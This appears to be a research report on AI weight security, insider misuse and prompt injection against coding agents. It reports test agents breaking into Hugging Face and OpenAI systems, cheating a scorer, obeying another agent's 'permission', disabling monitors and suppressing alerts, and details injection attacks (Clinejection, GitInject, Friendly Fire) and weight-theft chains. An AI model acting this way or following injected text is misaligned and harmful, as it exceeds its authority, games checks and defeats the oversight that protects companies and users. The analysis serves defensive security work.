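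A critic in the same discussion doubted that any company would accept the isolation that SL5 requires, or that the measures would keep a leading state's spies away from a file in use. The critic also objected that under formal security levels, security tends to mean enforcing a policy, and that perfect enforcement has limited value if nobody can write a perfect policy.

This second objection is more serious for internal use than for theft. A policy for the weights can simply say that only a certain 20 people may copy the file. But a policy for use has to distinguish an employee's proper requests from improper ones, and the two may have the same wording.

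### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, although no employee had told them to. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, to measure what its models could do. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release and had trained to be highly persistent.

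OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, without open internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had set up an unapproved message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, running code on 41 of its servers and downloading four private code repositories. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to Hugging Face, the intrusion also reached five customer datasets.

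The agents were trying to pass a test of 898 exercises, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. METR found that the agents on the message board had usually received an impossible exercise. They soon worked out how to produce correct answers by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check their method as well. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. It also says that the scorer never checked the method, so the attack could not have raised any scores.

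Some agents refused to take part. Another wrote that it should not harm real systems without authorization, but continued after a second agent posted a message that read like permission. This resembles prompt injection, except that the text came from one of the company's own agents instead of an outsider.

METR's figures are approximate. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says this removed nothing important to its conclusions, except in cases it points out. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also available to the public, accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity. He adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, despite their efforts to fool the scorer.

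#### OpenAI's own computers

On July 19, some of the agents also attacked OpenAI, running commands on its research computers and gaining administrator control of a cluster. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In a separate test the same day, agents based on a different unreleased model regained administrator access to another internal system using material that earlier agents had left behind.

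OpenAI treats these events as separate from the chain that led to Hugging Face and reports no effect on customer data or products. METR's investigation did not cover July 19, so this part of the account depends on OpenAI's own statements.

The events fit the IAPS division only roughly, because IAPS describes misuse as something people inside a company do with a model, and nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target. The harm was also far from catastrophic. Still, the attack is strong evidence that serious damage can start inside a developer without anyone stealing the weights, since the agents worked from OpenAI's own systems.

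#### Missed warnings and missing protections

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. They repaired it, and the tests resumed on July 7, but a day later the agents had a new message board.

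OpenAI had also switched off protections that it applies to the models its customers use. It had a reason to remove the filters that block hacking, because the test was meant to measure how well the model could hack. But OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, and these were not running during the test. Leaving them off is harder to defend, because a monitor that only raises an alarm doesn't interfere with the measurement.

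In later tests, OpenAI found that its ordinary ChatGPT setup and instructions could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the exercises. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI already knew what to look for when it ran both tests, so the same defenses might be less effective against a new kind of misbehavior. The company now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests a tool-using model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

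#### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's security practices. The complaint says that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. California wants a court to order changes, impose penalties and take any profits from the alleged violations.

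An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that California's suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models also hacked real systems during testing, which gives this argument some support. The argument is weaker against the charge that the problem was foreseeable, because OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response.

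### Which theft protections also help

IAPS's list of measures against internal misuse includes several that companies also use against weight theft, such as vetting staff, limiting access and requiring more than one person to approve a sensitive action. These measures work better against some of the three kinds of actor than against others.

#### Vetting

Background checks make it harder for spies and criminals to get jobs with access to helpful-only models. IAPS warns that even excellent vetting misses some foreign agents, and a check at hiring can't predict a grievance that develops years later. In a February 2026 risk report quoted by IAPS, Anthropic said its ASL-3 protections do not cover "sophisticated insiders."

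An AI agent has no employment history to check, so it can't be vetted the way a new employee is. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, point out that most of the US government's rules on insiders define an insider as a person, so they may not apply to a model with the same access. They recommend testing each model under hostile conditions in the setting where it will work, then monitoring it continuously. The memo concerns government agencies and contractors, but AI companies face the same difficulty with models that have access to their research clusters.

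The risk from models differs from the risk from people, so Pistillo and colleagues overstate the similarity when they call the two "functionally indistinguishable." The threat of prison may deter an employee but is unlikely to deter an agent. However, a company can run the same agent through a thousand tests and read much of its reasoning, which no employer can do with a job candidate.

#### Access limits

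When fewer people are allowed to use a model, fewer can misuse it and an intruder has fewer accounts to steal. IAPS wants companies to count the staff at each level of access, with a separate count for models that have reduced filters. These counts are more useful than a count of staff who can copy the weights, because someone who can only send prompts may still be able to do great harm.

Limiting which staff could use the research model did not prevent the July attack. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used it, but the trouble came from the model itself. Limits on what the agents could reach were more relevant. The draft SL5 Standard calls for a network with no external connections, which would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face if the isolation had held. But OpenAI had also intended its test environment to be isolated. Isolating a network also does little to protect the systems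 inside it, as the events of July 19 illustrate.

RAND's limit on outgoing data wouldn't stop an intruder who uses the model to design a weapon, because the design is far smaller than the weights.

#### Approval by two people

Two-person approval works well for actions that are rare and easy to describe. A company can require it before anyone copies the weights, opens a connection to the internet or gives a colleague a helpful-only model. It could have helped in a case from outside AI that Pistillo and colleagues cite. Terry Childs, a network engineer for San Francisco, used his legitimate administrative access to the city's network to deny others control over parts of it.

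Nobody can approve every request to a model this way. The July agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Reviewing each one for ten seconds would have taken a person more than eight days without sleep, and would have covered only what the agents sent to one another.

#### The wrong purpose

The hardest case is an employee who passed the background check, is authorized to use the model, and uses it for something the company would never allow. Suppose a biologist at an AI company tests whether a helpful-only model can assist with dangerous viruses, a job that requires asking about them. If the biologist keeps one of the answers for a private project, the log will still show an approved person doing approved work. IAPS argues mainly from what such an employee could do rather than from known cases, so nobody can say how often this happens.

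A company can narrow the gap by granting access for a particular project and a limited time, and by having someone outside the team compare the requests with the project's plan. The reviewer would need to know enough biology to recognize when a question went beyond what the test required. IAPS also asks whether models refuse clearly harmful instructions even from authorized staff. Refusing would be a good default for most employees, but it can't apply to the testers who need a model without refusals, so their work deserves the closest review.

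Automated monitoring can cover far more requests than people can. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the agents might not have continued for another week after June 27, if the alert had been rated that severe.

Monitors also need protection. California's complaint cites an OpenAI report from October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. An employee with enough access could presumably do the same. Turning off a monitor is rare and easy to describe, so it is a good candidate for two-person approval, and neither approver should be an AI agent.

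## From a hijacked coding agent to the model weights

Weight theft and application attacks are hardest to separate inside AI companies. Their coding agents read text from outside, run code and hold credentials, sometimes on networks that lead to the weights, so a prompt injection against one of these agents could end in weight theft. RAND included this possibility, as "prompt-triggered code execution", among its 38 attack routes. If this route is practical, an assessor can't grade a company's protection against theft without also examining its agents.

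### The steps of the attack

Five things would have to happen in order:

1. An attacker plants text where an AI company's coding agent will read it, such as a bug report or the documentation of a free software library.
2. The agent follows the text and runs the attacker's code.
3. The code finds credentials on the machine or in a system connected to it.
4. The credentials open a system that can read the weights.
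5. The weights leave the company before anyone stops the transfer.

The attacker must complete all five steps, so a company can prevent the theft by reliably blocking any one of them. Planting text takes almost no effort, but getting from an ordinary work machine to the weights is much harder, because it requires a conventional break-in to what should be the best-defended part of the network.

### Clinejection

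The best-documented case of the early steps involves Cline, an open-source coding agent with about 5 million installs. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers added a second agent, running on Claude, to sort the bug reports that anyone can file on the project's GitHub page. The security researcher Adnan Khan explains in *Clinejection* how a stranger could take over this second agent by filing one report.

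The report's title went straight into the agent's prompt, and the agent had permission to run commands. Khan wrote a title that made installing a certain program look like a necessary first step. Claude installed the program in every test in his copy of the project.

This takeover gave an attacker little by itself, because Cline had restricted what the agent could do on GitHub. The only secret the attacker could reach directly was an Anthropic API key. But GitHub let the agent's job share a cache of reusable files with the job that published Cline's nightly test version. An attacker could fill the cache until GitHub discarded the genuine files, replace them with tampered ones and wait for the nightly job to load them. The tampered files could then copy that job's publishing credentials, which could also be used to publish the version that ordinary users install.

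Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, and followed up several times but got no substantive reply. He published his findings on February 9, and Cline removed the agent the same day. Cline also meant to cancel its publishing credentials but deleted the wrong one. On February 17, someone used a credential that was still active to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line tool that installed a second agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later.

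A researcher at the security firm Endor Labs considered the overall impact low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start its background service (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). An attacker with the same credential could have delivered password-stealing software instead.

Nobody has publicly identified the attacker, and accounts differ on how certain the method is. Khan only presumes that the attacker used the flaw he had found. An independent investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes that the attacker came across Khan's test before he published it and then used the prompt injection to steal the credentials. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* qualifies its account with "reportedly." The timing supports the investigation's conclusion, because Khan found signs of a tampered cache in Cline's nightly jobs from January 31 to February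 3, while the flaw was still open.

The cache is the important link for weight security. The agent had no publishing credentials and no direct access to the job that had them. A reviewer who checked only the agent's permissions could have missed the danger, because the path to that job ran through shared storage, which few people would call a connection.

### Attacks on other coding agents

Cline's setup was unusually permissive, but researchers have since hijacked agents from much larger companies. In April 2026, Aonan Guan, working with two Johns Hopkins University researchers, disclosed an attack called "Comment and Control." It worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. These tools read text that outsiders submit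 to a software project, and Guan used that text to make them reveal credentials.

Anthropic paid him $100 for the discovery, GitHub paid $500 and Google paid an undisclosed sum. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* that none of them published an advisory, so people running older versions may not have known they needed to update.

In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested such tools more systematically, using a framework they built that creates a temporary GitHub project, submits an attack and checks what the agent actually did. They tried 11 attacks on five automated setups that used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one severe attack.

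Some of the most serious attacks used a configuration file. Coding agents look for files such as CLAUDE.md, in which a project's owners leave standing instructions. A stranger can include one in a *pull request*, a proposed change to the project's code. The automated setup then loads the file as trusted guidance before the agent starts its review, so the stranger can tell the agent how to review the change.

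The results apply only to projects that let an outsider's submission start the agent without anyone's approval. Isbarov and colleagues also changed one trigger in Google's setup, which made the project's secrets available during outsiders' pull requests. Their findings therefore don't measure the share of real projects at risk. But the tools are common. A GitHub search in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that mentioned Anthropic's version.

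The team also compared live results with those from three simulators. Of 69 possible attack channels, 14 worked in live runs. AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks that CaMeL's designers used, predicted that 10 of those 14 would fail. The other two simulators missed all 14. They had no equivalent of the data left behind on a real machine, such as a credential that a standard GitHub tool had saved in a settings file. The simulators weren't designed for this purpose, but the comparison suggests that an assessor who tests a company's model without testing the machines it runs on could miss attacks that work.

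An attacker can also reach an agent on a programmer's own computer. In mid-2026, AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, demonstrated an attack it called "Friendly Fire." The researchers added a few files to a copy of geopy, a free library for looking up geographic locations, and asked Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex to test its security. Both agents ran a security-checking script that the documentation recommended, and the script secretly launched a malicious program.

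Both agents were in modes that let an automated classifier approve most commands, which their makers recommend over removing the checks. The attack worked on three Claude models and GPT-5.5. In some runs, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the added files as not belonging to the original library but ran the program anyway. Claude Code had detected and stopped a cruder real-world injection, in which the maintainer of another library openly told agents to delete code, so disguising the command as routine advice evidently helped. AI Now Institute repeated its attack "numerous times, with success" but gave no success rate, so the test shows that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is.

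The results closest to the AI companies' own systems came from the security firm Novee in August. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that Novee found critical flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI running with default settings in the companies' own code repositories. A single GitHub issue from a stranger could start an attack that led to stolen credentials or tampered software. According to notes on Novee's talk, *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, the speaker chose these companies so that nobody could blame the flaws on ignorance of how agents work.

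### Where the public evidence stops

None of these attacks reached a model's weights, and there appears to be no public case of a hijacked coding agent doing so. The AI Now Institute stopped once its program ran and didn't try to gain more privileges or move to another machine. The Cline attacker got publishing credentials. Novee's findings concern company repositories, which may have no connection to the computers that hold the weights.

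Some evidence suggests that code inside an AI company can get further. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got into its research computers and could read stored secrets. Nobody had hijacked the agents, and nobody has reported that they took weights. But an attacker who controlled a similar agent might find similar secrets.

The public record therefore supports the first three steps well, the fourth only indirectly and the fifth not at all. The missing evidence doesn't make the whole attack implausible, because outside researchers have no permission to practice on a developer's weights and a successful theft might stay secret.

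### An illustrative calculation

Some invented numbers help to show which steps matter most. Suppose that in 1,000 sessions a month, a company's coding agents read text that an attacker has planted. The attacker hijacks 1 percent of them. Of the hijacked sessions, 5 percent can reach the weights, and 10 percent of those leak a copy without anyone stopping it. The expected number of thefts per month is then

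1,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.05.

This amounts to 0.6 expected thefts a year. If each session independently has a 0.005 percent chance of ending in theft, the chance that none of the year's 12,000 sessions does is 0.99995 to the power of 12,000, or about 55 percent. That leaves about a 45 percent chance of at least one theft.

| Illustrative change | Expected thefts per month | Chance of at least one in a year |
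|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 45% |
| Hijacked sessions fall from 1% to 0.5% | 0.025 | 26% |
| Hijacked sessions that can reach the weights fall from 5% to 0.05% | 0.0005 | 0.6% |
| Attackers choose their targets, so 50% of hijacked sessions can reach the weights | 0.5 | 99.8% |

A hijack rate of 1 percent is within the range of recent public tests, but there are no published figures for the other rates. The table is not a forecast for any real company.

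Because the rates multiply, a hundredfold cut in any of them would have the same effect. A company can cut agents' reach that much with ordinary network design, by removing connections and credentials that most agents don't need, but an equal cut in successful injections would depend on how a model responds to text that nobody has written yet.

The independence assumption could be wrong in either direction. Real sessions share the same models and software, so a new trick might work on hundreds in one day and then on none for months. If thefts cluster like this, the expected number stays the same, but the chance of at least one falls. Uncertainty about the rates has a similar effect. If reach is equally likely to be zero or 10 percent, the average is still 5 percent, but the chance of a theft within a year falls to about 35 percent.

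Targeting could instead raise the estimate, and is probably the bigger concern. An attacker who knows which libraries the training team uses would plant the text there, so the share of *hijacked* sessions that can reach the weights may be far higher than the share of all sessions that can. The calculation needs the share for hijacked sessions, and the last row of the table shows how much the difference could matter.

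### How the draft SL5 Standard would break the chain

The most detailed public plan for cutting off access to the weights is the draft SL5 Standard. Thiergart and colleagues published it in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that consulted security staff from several AI companies. It is an *overlay* on the general catalog of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), meaning a set of additions and changes to the catalog for one kind of system.

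This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so that companies could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company whose models are close to doing AI research on their own. Such a company would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could more easily accept a network that customers can't reach.

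#### Two zones

The outer zone is the isolated, or *air-gapped*, SL5 Network. It can cover several sites joined by encrypted links. Each link passes through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

It contains the *weight enclaves*, isolated areas where the company uses the weights and from which little data can leave. Each enclave occupies a single facility. Training, fine-tuning, inference and research on the model's internal workings all happen in the enclaves because they need the weights.

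Only approved code can run in an enclave. Developers must test and then cryptographically sign it, so that the enclave's machines can reject anything altered or unapproved. The draft also bans interactive coding inside enclaves. A coding agent's model would therefore run inside the enclave, while the programs it wrote would run outside, in confined environments with few privileges.

If planted text hijacked this agent, the attacker's code would start outside the enclave, in the outer zone, where it could still spoil experiments or steal research notes. To reach the weights, it would have to pass testing and signing, or misuse code that the company had already approved. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker might do the latter by combining several permitted operations into a way of sending data out, and that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

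The air gap also makes the attack harder to steer, because the attacker can't see what the hijacked agent finds or send it new instructions. The original text has to contain every instruction the agent will need.

#### Screening outside data

An air-gapped company still needs software, research papers and training data from outside. Under the draft, the company holds this material in a physically separate staging area until automated detectors have screened it. The rule applies to anything a model might read, including images and configuration files. Staff review at least a sample of what the detectors quarantine.

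The screening targets the first step of the chain, but it is the least dependable part of the plan. Thiergart and colleagues call robust detection of hostile content "an open research problem" and want companies to fund work on it. AI Now Institute's documentation file illustrates the difficulty, because a recommendation to run a security check before submitting code looks like sound advice. Thiergart and colleagues also recommend recording which version of a detector screened each item, so that the company can rescan old data when detectors improve.

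#### Limiting what can leave

The last barrier is a cap on the rate of outgoing data, like the one RAND describes at SL3. Hardware enforces it, so it works even if nobody has noticed the attack. If the weights take up 2 terabytes (16 trillion bits) and the cap is 1 megabit per second, the transfer would take 16 million seconds, or about 185 days.

The same connection could carry roughly 20,000 English words a second, which would be plenty for a research team that reads the model's answers but might be too little for thousands of agents that exchange code and data all day. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave. They leave the cap's size open because it depends on the model and the threat. To save bandwidth, they suggest removing a model's written reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. Any monitor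 that reads the reasoning would then have to run inside the enclave too.

The cap would also require larger transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted physical drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

A thief could shorten the 185-day transfer by compressing the weights. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) observe that a thief can compress a model more than usual, because the copy doesn't have to be ready to run and any damage can be repaired later with further training. They compressed a small model with 1.5 billion parameters by what they count as a factor of 16. After repair, it scored 54.9 percent on a standard knowledge test, compared with 56.5 percent for the original. They think a factor of 100 may be possible with large models. A factor of 16 would cut the transfer to about 12 days,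 and a factor of 100 would cut it to about 2 days.

The evidence for 100-fold compression is weaker. It comes partly from a 70-billion-parameter model whose compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals, but Brown and colleagues didn't fully test the compressed model. They did test a 7-billion-parameter model, which lost 22 points at about 11-fold compression, though they gave it much less repair training. A cautious company should still set its cap as though 100-fold compression were possible. It would have to lower the cap to 10 kilobits per second for a copy compressed that much to take 185 days to send out.

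A slower theft gives the company more chances to notice it. Brown and colleagues model a different setting, in which a thief inside an ordinary commercial service hides data in the replies to 200,000 fake accounts. They assume a 0.1 percent chance of detection per day, so a theft lasting n days succeeds with probability 0.999^n. With their figures for a text-only service, stealing an uncompressed copy of a model the size of GPT-4 would take 6,000 days and almost certainly fail. With 32-fold compression, it would take about 188 days and succeed 83 percent of the time. The detection rate is a guess, and keeping it constant probably favors the thief, since 200,000 fake accounts should be easier to notice than 200. Even so, in the illustrative calculation above, the share of thefts that go undetected depends heavily on the cap.

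### Which application controls belong in weight security

An application control is part of weight security if its failure would bring someone closer to obtaining a copy of the weights. RAND uses nearly the same test to decide whether an attack counts as successful.

By this test, weight security should cover the permissions and credentials of every coding agent that has a path to the weights. An assessor would also need to trace indirect paths, including caches and build systems, since Cline's publishing credentials were exposed through such a path. Weight security should also cover automated code review if it helps decide what runs in an enclave. Isbarov and colleagues got reviewing agents to overlook malicious changes, so an agent's approval shouldn't be enough to get code signed.

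Tests of these agents against prompt injection should also count toward a security level, provided the testers attack the real setup. A model's score in a simulated office reveals little about the files and credentials on a particular company's machines.

The value of human approval is less clear. Isbarov and colleagues note that a maintainer can block every attack they studied by withholding approval, but the project then loses the automatic review. The AI Now Institute doubts that people who approve commands all day keep paying attention, and it advises against letting any agent that can run code read untrusted material. Few AI companies would accept that rule for all their programming, but it is much more reasonable for the small number of agents that work on the enclave's own software, where a mistake could expose the weights.

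Most other application controls, including defenses for a customer's email assistant and filters that block requests for malware, do not help protect the weights from theft. Even inside an AI company, a hijacked agent could do great harm without getting any closer to the weights, for example by adding malicious code to a product that millions of people install.

The number of agents that need theft-level protection depends on the network. In a company with a well-isolated enclave, only the few agents that help write or check the enclave's code may need it. Without an enclave, a coding agent on almost any researcher's laptop could need it.

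## What theft and access cost attackers, and what each yields

An attacker who has hijacked a coding agent still needs several steps to copy the model's weights, and gets no copy for that effort if the last step fails. Opening an account to use a closed model takes a few minutes, so someone who only wants to use the model needs a strong reason to steal it. Whether theft is worthwhile depends on the attacker's budget and purpose, and on how soon an equally good model will be available for anyone to download.

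### The price of each route

An attacker trying to steal model weights spends most of the money before having anything to use. In RAND's categories, a criminal syndicate can spend up to $1 million on one operation and a leading state up to $1 billion on a top priority, but neither budget guarantees success.

A successful thief also needs hardware to run the model. RAND's 2024 estimate puts inference at no more than $5,000 per billion tokens, but a thief has to keep the whole model in memory even when nobody is using it. A 2-terabyte model needs at least ten chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each. At an assumed rent of $5 per chip per hour, ten chips cost about $36,500 a month, not counting working memory or engineers to keep the system running. In return, the thief gets a permanent copy that the developer can't monitor, filter or switch off.

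An attacker pays the ordinary customer price for an account, or nothing if they use someone else's key. The hacktivist who targeted European political parties, for example, used stolen keys, whose owners presumably paid for the requests. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that criminals can now also buy jailbroken models, custom models and AI-powered hacking services on underground markets. Stolen and resold accounts appear to have no reliable public price, so any figure for one is an assumption.

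The developer keeps some control over what an account can do. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, covers safeguards during inference, monitoring after launch, account enforcement and a trusted access program called Fairwind. A ban is only a nuisance to a criminal who can get another account cheaply. The developer's logs may matter more to a spy, because requests about a target reveal who the target is.

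An attacker who wants privacy can also download an open-weight model and remove its refusals. This provides the main benefit of theft, unsupervised use, without stealing anything. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that on September 1 the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on a general index, at 60 percent of the price. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but it took the scores from an outside tester, Artificial Analysis.

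Open models are also good enough for some serious attacks. Lee's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* describes how the research group Epoch AI tested GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai. The model studied Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. A gang could buy about a thousand such attacks for the price of one $1 million attempt to steal model weights, although each attack would stop working on a victim's computer once the update arrived.

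### What attackers use now

Recent attacks fit this comparison. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a warning about attackers who use AI agents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency linked the falling cost of attacks largely to hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." These frameworks let a model operate hacking tools and were intended for security testers.

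The NCSC found that the frameworks search thoroughly, learn quickly from failure and cost little to run at scale. They are also noisy, so for now they are easy to detect. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw. An attacker looking for a forgotten key or an unprotected API doesn't need the best model, so stealing one would help little.

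Martin notes an FBI warning that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex, the framework that was getting the most attention. But attackers' use of cheap tools is only weak evidence that they don't want stolen weights, because they may be unable to get them.

### A break-even condition

A simple formula shows what would have to be true for theft to pay. It uses five quantities:

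- *F* is the fixed cost of the attempt, including the expected cost of getting caught.
- *p* is the chance that the attempt succeeds.
- *v* is the monthly value of the stolen model beyond that of the best alternative, such as an account or an open model.
- *c* is the extra monthly cost of running the stolen model.
- *T* is the number of months from the thief's first use of the model until an equally capable open model appears.

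If the theft succeeds, the thief gains *v* − *c* each month for *T* months. After that, anyone can download a model just as good, and the stolen copy no longer gives its owner an advantage. The thief pays *F* whether or not the attempt succeeds. On average, then, theft pays if

*p* × (*v* − *c*) × *T* > *F*.

The value *v* is easy to overestimate because it excludes what attackers could earn without the theft. Suppose a gang could earn $300,000 a month with an unrestricted frontier model, but could already earn $100,000 a month with resold accounts, after accounting for refusals, bans and fees. The theft would add only $200,000 a month.

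The formula also treats the advantage as ending on a single day, when in practice it shrinks as open models improve, so theft looks somewhat better than it is. On the other hand, the formula assumes that attackers care only about the average result, but a government might accept a poor average result for the chance of a large gain.

### How long a stolen model stays ahead

Estimates of *T* usually start from the gap between open and closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) looks for the first day a publicly available closed model had reached an open model's score on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. Mozilla uses METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) measures the gap in cybersecurity with an Epoch AI index of hacking ability.

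| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open model overall, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, on the same day | 177 days |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks, September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Most criminals can ignore the second row, because nothing stops them from using a Chinese model. The last row matters more to those who want the model for hacking. That row may already be out of date, since Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4.

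These gaps measure past leads, but a thief needs to know how long the stolen model will keep its lead. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 launched, matched that model. A thief who had taken Fable 5.1 on its launch day would have had a 64-day lead, and one who took it a month later would have had about half that. The 93-day figure is larger only because it includes a further 29 days in which no better open model came out. Several earlier flagship open models were between two and six months behind at launch, so *T* is hard to predict even for a model that is already public.

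A slow theft uses up some of this time. If a cap on outgoing data stretched the transfer to 185 days, as in the earlier example, an open model as good as Fable 5.1 would have appeared before the transfer was half finished. The cap can therefore remove much of the theft's value even if the thief eventually gets a full copy.

### Three attackers

The waiting times for released models roughly follow the estimates above. All other numbers in this table are assumptions. For the unreleased model, the assumptions are that a state steals it six months before launch and that an open equivalent appears six months after launch.

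| | Fraud gang | State, released model | State, unreleased model | Rival developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost (*F*) | $1 million | $100 million | $100 million | $135 million |
| Chance of success (*p*) | 5% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Extra value per month (*v*) | $200,000 | $50 million | $50 million | $30 million |
| Running cost per month (*c*) | $50,000 | $10 million | $10 million | $5 million |
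| Months of advantage (*T*) | 3 | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| Expected gain before fixed cost | $22,500 | $72 million | $144 million | $15 million |
| Does theft pay? | No | No | Yes | No |

#### The fraud gang

The gang's expected gain is about 2 percent of its fixed cost. Even if success were certain, the theft would bring in only $450,000 against a cost of $1 million. Using the longer cybersecurity gap would roughly double the expected gain, but it would still be far too small to cover the cost. To break even at a 5 percent chance of success, the gang would need the stolen model to stay ahead for about 11 years.

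AI could make break-ins much cheaper, which might bring the fixed cost well below $1 million. But the same tools would also help the gang steal money directly from banks and shops. A gang might also steal weights to sell, which the example leaves out. It would need a buyer who could trust that the weights were genuine and who expected to use them before an open model made them worthless.

#### The rival developer

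A rival company already has chips, engineers and a strong model. Its direct costs might be only $10 million, so theft would pay if nobody found out. In the table, a 25 percent chance of exposure, at a cost of $500 million in lawsuits, sanctions and lost customers, raises the fixed cost by $125 million. With these figures, any chance of exposure above 1 percent is enough to deter the company.

That result depends on a court or government being able to punish the thief. A company protected by its government might face no serious penalty, and would then weigh theft more as a state does. A rival can also use a third route, distillation, which needs only ordinary accounts.

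#### The state intelligence service

In the example, a state breaks even if the stolen model stays ahead for a little over eight months. Theft is therefore expected to lose money on a released model, which stays ahead for six months, but make money on an unreleased one, which stays ahead for a year. Theft protection can be useful without being perfect. Cutting the chance of success from 30 to 20 percent would reduce the expected gain from stealing the unreleased model to $96 million, just below the cost of the attempt.

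A shortage of hardware is unlikely to stop a state from using a stolen model, but it could limit the scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. China's share is more than enough for an intelligence service to run a few hundred copies, but it might be too little for a government to run millions of agents and serve a whole economy as well.

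### Why a short lag may not deter a state

Published estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones count only closed models that are publicly available. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A spy who stole GPT-4 at the start of its six months of internal use would have gained those six months, plus the time open models usually take to match a closed model after its release.

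Companies also withhold some finished models. In late September 2026, AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google was keeping Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the general public for the time being. But restricted models aren't always far ahead. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's general index, below the best models from two other companies. A state that stole Argon might have gained less than it expected, unless it wanted a particular ability that a general index doesn't measure well.

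The second reason is that some benefits last after an open model catches up. Thiergart and colleagues think states will have strong incentives to acquire models that can automate AI research, or to keep rivals from having them. A state that used a stolen model to improve its own would keep the improvements, along with any secrets it collected with the stolen model's help.

If *L* is the value of these lasting benefits, the condition becomes

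*p* × [(*v* − *c*) × *T* + *L*] > *F*.

For the released model in the table, *L* would have to reach about $93 million to make the theft worthwhile, which is not much by the standards of national AI programs. This is the best argument for strong theft protection even when open models are only three months behind. The argument applies mainly to models that can do valuable research and to the few states able to steal them.

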